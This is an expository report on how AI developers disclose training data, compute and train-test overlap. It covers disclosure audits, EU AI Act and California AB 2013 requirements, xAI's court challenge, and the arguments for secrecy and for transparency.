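Islam and Zaman examined whether developers still disclose what they used to. They scored 41 releases (27 open-weight and 14 fully open) from 17 model families on the 24 Index indicators that concern pretraining. They used ChatGPT to collect the evidence and propose scores. One author then checked every score against the sources, and the other checked them again.

The open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24, with scores from 1 to 10. The fully open releases averaged 16.07, with scores from 14 to 18, so all of them were better documented than any open-weight release.

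Part of that gap follows from the method. Islam and Zaman divided the releases into the two groups by access to data and code, and two of the indicators give points for that same access. All 14 fully open releases earned both points, and no open-weight release earned either. Four more indicators cover licensed data and data from a developer's own products, and a developer can earn these points by stating that it used no such data. The fully open releases averaged 3.9 of these four points, and the open-weight releases averaged 0.2. Together, the six indicators account for more than half of the difference between the two groups' average scores.

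None of the 41 releases earned the point for giving outsiders access to the data, because the guidance asks developers to name an organisation that has access. Even OLMo 3, whose data anyone can download, did not earn it. No release earned the point for train-test overlap either, because a developer has to report the overlap for every test it publishes.

Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in the same family, making 24 comparisons. Scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Across all 24, developers lost credit 38 times and gained it 28 times.

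The net loss of ten points came entirely from the open-weight families, which had 33 losses and 23 gains. The fully open families had five of each. Two releases account for the whole net loss. Llama 2 lost a net four points, and Falcon 2, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, lost a net six. Gains and losses across the other 22 comparisons cancel out. The audit is better evidence that developers often drop particular facts from one release to the next than that disclosure is steadily declining.

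DeepSeek is the clearest case of a steady decline. Its first three releases scored 6 each, V3 scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash scored 3. V3 lost two points for data processing but gained one for disclosing its chips. V3.2 lost the point for chips, and V4-Flash lost the point for explaining whether the model was derived from an earlier one.

The GPU-hours and cost in the V3 report never earned a point under the Index's all-or-nothing rules for compute and duration, even though readers can calculate compute and duration from what DeepSeek published. The fall from 6 to 3 therefore reflects neither arguably DeepSeek's most useful disclosure nor arguably its most serious omission.

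In this audit, a new release lost a point if its developer reused the previous release's data without saying so. A loss therefore doesn't mean that the developer withdrew a document or intended to hide something.

### The November audit

Türkoğlu mainly wanted to check whether release reports include tests of the new ideas they present, but also recorded what the reports disclose about training. Türkoğlu used the documentation of a popular Hugging Face software library, which contained 171 language-model architectures on 13 November 2026, to find 64 eligible reports. Türkoğlu then drew 40 of them at random, keeping each period's share of the sample in proportion to its share of the eligible reports.

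Of the 40 reports, 29 give the number of pretraining tokens, 12 give the compute, and two describe the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. Only the 2024 report on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts relative of OLMo, does all three. OLMoE is a small model. Its developers trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens using 256 H100 chips for about ten days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3.

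Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report separately, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation the models used appeared in the report, but it couldn't check whether they had understood the text.

The two coders agreed well on compute (Cohen's kappa of 0.88) and token counts (0.81) but poorly on data mixtures (0.30). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The coders disagreed about the mixture in 10 of the 40 reports. Türkoğlu calls the count of rebuildable mixtures (two) the least certain number in the study, and the count of complete reports (one) depends on it.

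Two assessments of the first OLMo model's data disclosure differed because their rules allowed different sources. Türkoğlu's coders read only the main report and found no usable description of the data mixture. Islam and Zaman also looked at dataset papers, code and model cards, where OLMo's developers had put the information, and found that outsiders can rebuild the data.

### Why the audits disagree about compute

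Islam and Zaman credited 2 of 41 releases with disclosing their compute, while Türkoğlu counted 12 of 40.

| | October audit | November audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 41 chosen releases | 40 reports, drawn at random from 64 |
| Documents | Reports, model cards, dataset papers and code | Main report only |
| Coding | Language model, then both authors | Language models only |
| What counts as compute | A total, with the method of measurement | A stated amount, which can be chips and days |
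| Credited | 2 | 12 |

The stricter rule explains much of the difference. Both samples include the reports on GPT-NeoX, Falcon and DeepSeek-V3. Türkoğlu counted all three as giving their compute, while Islam and Zaman counted none of them because they didn't regard chip-hours or a list of hardware as a measured total.

The samples also differ. Islam and Zaman's two credited releases, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, aren't among Türkoğlu's 40. Türkoğlu's sample goes back to 2020 and includes speech and image models, which Islam and Zaman left out. The higher count shows how often a reader gets any figure to start from, and the lower count shows how rarely a developer states a total and explains where it came from.

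Both audits cover only some open-weight models, and their samples favour well-documented ones. Islam and Zaman normally required a technical report, which excluded Llama 4. Türkoğlu selected only from architectures with a linked paper, which ruled out 80 of the 171. Disclosure across all open-weight models is therefore probably worse than either set of counts suggests.

Coding is a weakness in both studies because neither measured agreement between independent human readers. Islam and Zaman checked their scores by hand, but the second author saw the first author's decisions. Türkoğlu measured agreement only between language models.

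### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines disclosure among the most downloaded open models. The team had complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They took the 200 most downloaded models for each week, which gave 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators then recorded, among other things, whether the developer had made each model's training data available.

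Models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. That year, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without disclosed training data more often than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires information about the data.

The share fell a lot, but it could have fallen this far even if no developer had started disclosing less, because people began downloading different kinds of models. Before late 2022, the average downloaded model had only 217 million parameters. Most downloads were of models that classify or compare text and images, which developers had often trained on well-known public datasets. People later moved to much larger models that generate text and pictures, whose developers said less about their data.

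Longpre and colleagues also found that users don't avoid models with undisclosed data. DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded of the models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

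## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom, 2023 to 2026

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of large AI models to record how much compute, time and energy they used in training, but they have to disclose those figures only if a regulator asks. They must also publish a summary of the training data and give a technical description of the model to businesses that build on it. In the United States, the federal government had a reporting rule for the largest training runs until January 2025, and California now requires a public summary of training data. None of these laws requires developers to publish their training compute or the number of chips they used.

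| Rule | Recipient | Data | Compute and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | Federal government | Nothing | Notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the location and power of very large clusters |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Regulators, on request | Types, origin, amount and selection | Parameters, compute, training time and energy |
| EU AI Act, Annex XII | Businesses that build on the model | Types, origin and selection | Architecture and parameters |
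| EU public summary | The public | Size in broad ranges, main public datasets, largest web domains | Nothing |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | High-level summary on 12 topics | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state | Nothing | Nothing specific |

### The American reporting rule and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

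Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips.

GPT-4 would have fallen well below the model threshold, since Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed rules for quarterly reports. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10^26 FLOP, came out the next month. xAI may have had to report that training run while it was under way, but only to the government.

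California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only to determine which developers it covers. These developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. Neither law requires developers to disclose their data sources, chips or compute totals. A developer that acknowledges being covered reveals only that it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold.

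### What European regulators can ask for

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. All the leading closed models took far more compute than that.

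The EU AI Act requires each provider to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists what it must include, such as the architecture, number of parameters, compute, training time and energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy figure can estimate it from the compute. The documentation must also cover where the data came from, how much there was, and how the provider selected and cleaned it. OpenAI would have to document almost everything it declined to publish about GPT-4.

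The provider keeps this documentation and hands it over only if the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, or a national authority asks for it. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice (in Italian, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) includes a standard form for the documentation. Under the Code, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the regulator's work at that time. Officials who receive the information must keep it confidential.

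A company could therefore complete the form without anyone outside the company reading it. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 promise to share further details with selected third parties, except that a public authority can now demand them. If the AI Office asks for Astra's training compute, OpenAI has to provide the figure, but readers of the system card still won't learn it.

The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra duties on safety testing, security and incident reporting. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the list doesn't have to include their compute.

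Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for regulators or business customers if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also counts post-training compute, which would very probably put the model above the threshold. If the model is above it and DeepSeek offers it in the EU, the company would have to give the AI Office, on request, the compute and training time that it left out of its public report.

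### Signing the Code and telling the public more

A company that signs the Code of Practice agrees to complete the documentation form, and the Code encourages it to consider publishing some of the contents. In *MÖVE* (2026), Dalerci, Michael and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned company, compared language models for use in public offices and tested whether signatories tell the public more.

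The study scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions, 20 of them based on the Code's form. Each question was worth up to two points, for a maximum of 42. The study used only public documents, namely the provider's website, model cards and technical papers. Two people scored each model, and an AI agent then checked their work. A team member reviewed the 27.4% of answers on which the agent disagreed with them.

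| | Code signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 18 | 21 |
| Average total, out of 42 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |

Dalerci and colleagues attribute the signatories' small lead to their better descriptions of intended and prohibited uses. But the scoring also gave providers two points for signing the Code, more than the signatories' lead of 1.3. Without those two points, signatories average 25.6, below the non-signatories' 26.3.

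The comparison can't show that signing the Code makes a company more secretive. Only four providers in the sample had signed (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI), and many of the models came out before the Code existed. The non-signatories also included more developers of open-weight models, who tend to publish more about training. Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38 points. Its developers hadn't signed the Code, but they had designed the model with the AI Act in mind. Still, the results give no reason to treat a signature as evidence that a company publishes its data or compute.

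### What business customers can learn

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has to understand the model well enough to meet its own legal duties. *Annex XII* of the EU AI Act therefore gives the company a right to information that the public doesn't get, including the model's architecture and number of parameters. The model's provider must also describe the technical requirements for using the model, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

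Customers have no right to the compute, training time or energy figures, which only regulators can request. Trade secret protection also limits a provider's duty to disclose information to customers, so the provider has grounds to resist giving a precise answer. If the provider does answer, the contract may require the customer to keep the information private.

### What the EU's public summary has to contain

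Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has the form that every provider must complete. It covers all stages of training, whether or not the data are protected by copyright, and the provider must publish it no later than the day the model goes on the EU market. The main items are:

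- **Size.** For text, the provider ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have ranges of their own. The provider must also describe the types of content and the languages.
- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links each large dataset and describes the others in general terms. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data.
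- **Private datasets.** For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider says only whether it has such agreements and what type of data they cover. It names other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.
- **Web crawling.** The provider names its crawlers, describes their behaviour, gives the collection period and types of site, and lists the largest domains.
- **User data.** The provider says whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and names those products.
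- **Synthetic data.** The provider names the AI models on the market that generated training data and describes any others it used.
- **Data processing.** The provider explains how it respected requests not to use material for training and how it removed illegal content.

The size ranges are too broad to help estimate compute. Even the middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000. The European Commission says it left out the exact mixture of sources to protect trade secrets.

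Under the 3% rule, a provider never has to name more than 33 public datasets for each type of data. The rule can also leave important collections off the list. If a provider's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, it has to name only those with more than 300 billion. Books1 and Books2, the unidentified collections in GPT-3's training data, had 67 billion tokens together, so a public collection that size could go unnamed.

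Providers must rank the domains they crawled by the amount of content taken from each and list the top 10%. A company that crawled 20 million domains would have to list 2 million, which is why the Commission suggests a downloadable file. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission also recommends that providers answer individual enquiries from rightsholders about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

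### OpenAI's summary for Astra against the template

OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra follows most of the template but leaves out one of its most useful items.

| Required | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|
| Size range for text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Whether it has licences from rightsholders, yes or no | "Other", with an explanation |
| Description of private datasets not publicly known | General description, without names |
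| Top 10% of crawled domains | Types of site, with no domain names |
| Products that supplied user data | ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models on the market that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |

A newspaper can't tell from the form whether OpenAI crawled its website. If its site was large enough to be on the domain list, it could have checked there.

OpenAI was entitled to leave out the names of its private suppliers. But it also omitted the list of domain names, which the template requires separately from a description of site types. On the licensing question, the template allows only "Yes" or "No". The missing domain names matter more, because a website's owner could not learn from any other item on the form whether OpenAI had used the site.

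### California's law and the summaries published under it

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. In the EU, providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

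*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes the 12 topics that developers must cover under California's training-data law. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the types of data, and the number of data points, which can be a range. They must say whether the data include personal information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. They must also describe the data's purpose, any cleaning, the collection dates and the use of synthetic data. The law has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight developers.

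The law sets no standard form for the summaries, and they vary widely. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined summaries from three companies and found Anthropic's the most detailed. Anthropic tried to address every topic and gave some information on how it acquired and processed its data.

Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including those in Search, YouTube and its Pixel phones. Google said its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material, and that some contain personal information. The statement doesn't separate Gemini's data from that of an advertising tool, so it would fail the EU template's requirement to name the model.

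OpenAI's California summary also describes its systems as a group. It mostly repeats what OpenAI's system cards already said, in similar words, but adds that OpenAI uses synthetic data. It also helps explain why the EU form for Astra dates OpenAI's crawled data from March 2013. According to Popular AI, OpenAI said in California that it began collecting data around 2018, so the 2013 date probably refers to the age of the material or to earlier collection by someone else.

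### xAI's court challenge

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that the state was forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, that revealing trade secrets would amount to taking its property, and that the law was too vague.

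On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI could sue before the state had acted against it, because California wouldn't rule out doing so, but he found the company's property claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

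xAI has published a summary of its own, which names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. This weakens its claim of harm, since a rival could learn little from categories that most developers share. The company's stronger point is that the state could demand more. AB 2013 calls for a "high-level" summary but doesn't define the term, and it leaves the list of topics open. In its appeal, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

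California responded that the company hadn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. The state treats the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare AI systems and judge where those systems' biases might come from.

The appeal depends largely on how strictly the courts should review the law under the First Amendment. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Bernal applied the less demanding "intermediate scrutiny" after finding that the disclosures were probably commercial speech. California wants an even more lenient standard.

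Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force. The decision will settle only whether to block the law while the case continues.

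In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts warn that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for challenging disclosure rules than the standard California prefers. In a brief supporting disclosure, the Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

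### Three ways a disclosure rule can miss its aim

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency often fail for one of three reasons. A law may require information that doesn't serve its stated purpose (the specification gap), there may be no one to make companies comply or check their answers (the enforcement gap), or accurate answers may have no effect (the impact gap). They finished the paper in January 2026, soon after the first California summaries appeared and before OpenAI published its EU form for Astra.

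To explain the specification gap, they worked out the minimum information needed for each purpose. The table applies some of their standards to both public-summary laws.

| What someone wants to know | Minimum needed | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the data include personal information? | A statement by the developer | Partly | Yes |
| Is my book or name in the data? | A way to search the data | Voluntary answers about web domains | No |
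| Are test questions in the data? | A way to search the data | No | No |
| Do the data represent the population fairly? | A large random sample or all the data | No | No |
| Did the people who labelled the data receive fair pay? | Details of the workers and their pay | No | No |

The published summaries support their argument on copyright. One stated aim of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, yet a novelist can't tell from OpenAI's form whether Astra was trained on a particular novel. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted material is no more useful, because almost any large collection of web pages includes some.

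Search access to training data would help settle disputes over whether a developer used a particular text, but not all of them. A simple search for matching words can miss a paraphrase or translation. A model can also reproduce a passage that never appeared in its training data by combining fragments of other texts, so the output alone doesn't prove that the developer used the original.

A summary can be more useful than Shen and colleagues suggest when the question is simple. ChatGPT users who want to know whether OpenAI may train on their conversations need only a yes-or-no answer, which the EU form provides. Naming the models that generated synthetic data also serves the Commission's aim of showing when one model has been trained on another's output.

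American food labels offer a comparison for enforcing rules on summaries of AI training data. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AI summaries are harder to check, because an inspector can test food in a laboratory but usually can't recover a model's training data from its answers.

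AB 2013 sets no penalties. The state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not because the developer used their work. A company that fears a large copyright claim may therefore find it cheaper to disclose less than the law requires. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

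The EU has much stronger penalties. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can require corrections or seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The clearest effect so far came just before enforcement began. OpenAI's long-delayed summary for GPT-5.2 is dated three days before the start of enforcement, and its summary for GPT-5.5 four days before. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines encouraged OpenAI to finish the summaries, although earlier versions may have existed, because the template's date field records only the latest update.

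Fines may do less to improve the summaries' content. OpenAI published the Astra summary a month after the AI Office gained its powers, but left out the domain names. The AI Office could correct this without seeing the training data, because the omission is visible on the form. A false statement about the data's contents would be much harder to find, and the European Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works.

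The impact gap is harder to test because developers have been publishing summaries for less than a year. Shen and colleagues doubt that ordinary consumers will read the summaries, or that those who do could find a model trained on very different data. They also warn that companies can protect themselves by disclosing too broadly. When American law required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies faced little risk from over-reporting. Google's "may include" wording similarly protects the company whatever its datasets contain.

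They suggest designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. A complete list of the largest domains would suit that purpose. Reporters could compare developers' lists, and a publisher could look up its own site. An author whose work appeared on someone else's site would still need a way to search the text.

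## The arguments for withholding and for disclosing, tested

The first version of California's AB 2013 required "a description" of the data behind an AI system. Opponents warned that it would expose trade secrets and harm competition. As Shen and colleagues recount, legislators then reduced the requirement to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

Arguments like these are easier to judge for one type of information at a time, because a good reason to hide a training method may not justify hiding the number of chips.

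### Trade secrets and help to rivals

A developer may spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars learning how to train a better model. If it publishes its findings, competitors can skip the failed experiments, and the developer can no longer claim those findings as trade secrets. OpenAI gave competition as a reason for withholding details of how it trained GPT-4, and xAI is making the trade secret argument in court.

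Some advocates of transparency accept part of this. Helen Toner leads a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) opposed forcing American companies to reveal anything that would damage their competitiveness. She sorted their secrets into model weights, algorithms, training datasets and hardware. Algorithmic secrets include a model's architecture and the steps of its training, and a single sentence can be enough to reveal such a secret. For hardware, she considered chip designs the most sensitive secrets and didn't mention the number of chips in a training run.

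GPT-3 is a useful test of how much published details help rivals, because OpenAI described the model's size, settings and token count but kept the weights, code and training text private. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* presents case studies of nine models similar to GPT-3. It dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and the first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, to 23 months after the paper.

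The published settings saved some work. EleutherAI based its settings for GPT-NeoX on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for its own. The researcher who wrote the case studies guessed that this shortened the project by two weeks. He also guessed that having all the settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to copy a model like GPT-3, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. He thought that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have saved two months and Meta two weeks. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that publication helps small groups more than the large companies OpenAI was competing with.

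Chinchilla is a better example of a valuable secret. DeepMind needed more than 400 training runs to establish that developers should train smaller models on more text, and Meta built on the finding when it designed the first Llama models. A rival could have reached the same conclusion without the whole paper, by seeing that Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter while Gopher had about one, and comparing the two models' test scores. Disclosing total compute would not have revealed the finding, because DeepMind used the same amount for both models.

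Publishing a model's parameter and token counts can reveal a discovery that publishing only its total compute would not. Today, the split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning may reveal similar discoveries. If so, it would be safer for developers to publish total compute across all stages than a breakdown by stage.

Secrecy about GPT-4 doesn't seem to have held rivals back for long. Meta released Llama 3.1 16 months after GPT-4 and described the two as comparable. The gap between GPT-3 and OPT was longer, at 23 months. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because companies invested far more in language models after ChatGPT, and the main facts about GPT-4 may have leaked within four months.

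Some rivals may be held back more by a lack of chips than by a lack of knowledge. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Companies' own methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. On this evidence, knowing another developer's training recipe would help a company that wants a cheap model more than one trying to reach the frontier without enough chips.

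But the frontier result depends on guesswork, because companies hadn't published the compute for their largest models. Mertens and colleagues took estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models. The figure they used for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. They found that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2, the best model in the first part of their data, and GPT-4.5. With Epoch's figure, the growth would be about 80-fold.

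That difference affects the conclusion. Mertens and colleagues measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and found that ten times more compute adds 0.79. The best score rose by 2.5 on this scale. Using Epoch's figure and the same slope, the growth in compute would account for

0.79 × log10(80) ≈ 1.5,

or about 60% of the rise, instead of all of it. The team still found compute dominant after removing every model with a LifeArchitect.ai estimate, but doing so also removed many of the largest closed models.

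Publishing less in technical reports does not stop rivals from learning secrets in other ways. Toner describes a hacker who took information about OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023, and a Google employee who copied confidential files, many of them about the company's chips. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently as training material. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

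### Safety

The safety argument for withholding is that disclosing details which help rivals also makes AI more dangerous. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* argues that as capabilities spread, more developers come close to the lead, competition increases, and companies become less willing to put extra resources into making their systems safe. Published methods could also help someone deliberately build a harmful model. In 2023, OpenAI cited safety as a reason for withholding details, though Ilya Sutskever said this reason would matter mainly in the future.

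The argument that disclosure could help malicious groups is much stronger for training methods than for quantities. Published methods could help a group with little money make a small model work well. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and they warn that such savings also make misuse cheaper. Knowing that a company used 10^26 FLOP doesn't lower the cost of misuse. A large figure might encourage competitors to spend more, but executives already announce their chip counts and budgets.

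Secrecy can also make AI less safe. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, companies may keep safety techniques to themselves, leaving competitors to release less safe models or spend time rediscovering the same methods. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* says the most important subjects that employees know more about than outsiders are safety training and misuse prevention. But it also says that secrets about architecture or data mixtures probably don't matter much for understanding misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If that is right, companies would help safety most by publishing how they train their models to behave, and disclosing parameter counts would make little difference.

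*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations must weigh each insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. OpenAI gave the same two reasons for every item it withheld about GPT-4, and its statement showed no sign of such weighing.

### Security of facilities

Developers have good reason to withhold a data centre's building plans, network layouts and security procedures, which could help a thief or saboteur. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the model without the company's safeguards.

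But none of these belongs in a technical report, and the chip counts and training times that do belong there would be of little use to an intruder. Companies also advertise their largest sites, as OpenAI has done with Stargate and xAI with Colossus.

### Copyright lawsuits

A description of training data can supply evidence to people who want to sue. Companies rarely give this as their reason for secrecy, but Schmidt suspected in 2023 that it motivated OpenAI, and Shen and colleagues call the risk of litigation a powerful disincentive to full disclosure.

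The sums involved make the motive believable. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. That is many times what the company's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train.

In June 2025, before the settlement, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use and so didn't require permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic's main legal problem was therefore how it had acquired the books, which a full account of its data sources would have revealed.

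Secrecy protected Anthropic only until it was sued. Meta, which had named Books3 in its first Llama paper, did better in court, but not because it had disclosed the dataset. In June 2025 another judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use, largely because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

The risk of lawsuits is a reason to hide which sources a company used, how it acquired them and whether it had licences. It is not a reason to hide chips, compute, energy or a token count, which doesn't identify any author. It is also an awkward justification, because a person needs the information more when the company has more reason to fear that it infringed their rights.

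### The labour of documentation

Good documentation takes staff time. For the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers worked for several months with employees at many of the companies. Small developers have fewer people to do this work. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that burden small developers without changing what large companies do.

The argument that disclosure is too burdensome is weak for quantities. A company can't run its chips without knowing how many it is using, and its training software counts the tokens. EU law already requires records of compute, training time and energy, and publishing those figures would add only a few lines to a long system card.

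Tracing data is harder because a developer may have bought some datasets, inherited others from earlier models and crawled millions of websites, each with its own terms. The labour involved is a fair reason for a start-up to publish a shorter list of sources, but a much less convincing one for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

### Reproducible science

Scientists expect to repeat a result, or at least to check how someone reached it. To repeat a training run, they would need the code, the settings and the training text. Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that almost nobody could afford to repeat a frontier run, and that a company selling a product doesn't owe other researchers instructions for reproducing it.

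Much useful research can be done without a company's code and data. Hoffmann and colleagues started from the published sizes and token counts of other companies' models. In Mertens and colleagues' study, a compute figure from OpenAI would have removed the largest uncertainty about GPT-4.5. The scientific case for disclosing total compute, active parameters and tokens is therefore strong, even when a company keeps its code and data private.

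### Reading test scores

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, make the narrower request that a developer which publishes scores on public tests either release its training data or report how much of each test appeared in that data. They compare this to statisticians reporting confidence intervals with their results. Because the developer chooses which test scores to publish, it also decides how many tests it has to check for overlap.

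"Language model developers should report train-test overlap" reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found enough information to assess the overlap between training and test data for nine. Four of the nine had released their training data, and the other five had published their methods and results. IBM, which later scored highest on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, had published no overlap analysis. In 2025 the Index applied a stricter standard and found that no company disclosed overlap adequately.

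Shortly after GPT-4's release, an outside tester found that it solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of a set of newer ones. The sample was small and the newer problems may have been harder, but such a sharp break suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the older answers. GPT-4 is one of the five models with published overlap statistics, so reporting overlap for some tests doesn't protect readers from misreading scores on others.

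Outsiders have several ways to look for overlap without the training data:

- They can give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word.
- They can check how surprising the model finds each word, since a text it has seen should contain few surprises.
- They can test whether it prefers a test's questions in their published order.

Zhang and colleagues consider all of these methods much weaker than searching the training data. A developer could train its model not to reveal what it has memorised, and some of the methods work only if the text appeared often enough in training. New or secret tests avoid part of the problem, but a new test can end up in the training data of later models, and the public has to trust whoever keeps a secret one.

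Overlap statistics can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, a public dataset, and found a match for a stock LSAT phrase, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". This match shows only that the data probably contained LSAT-style questions.

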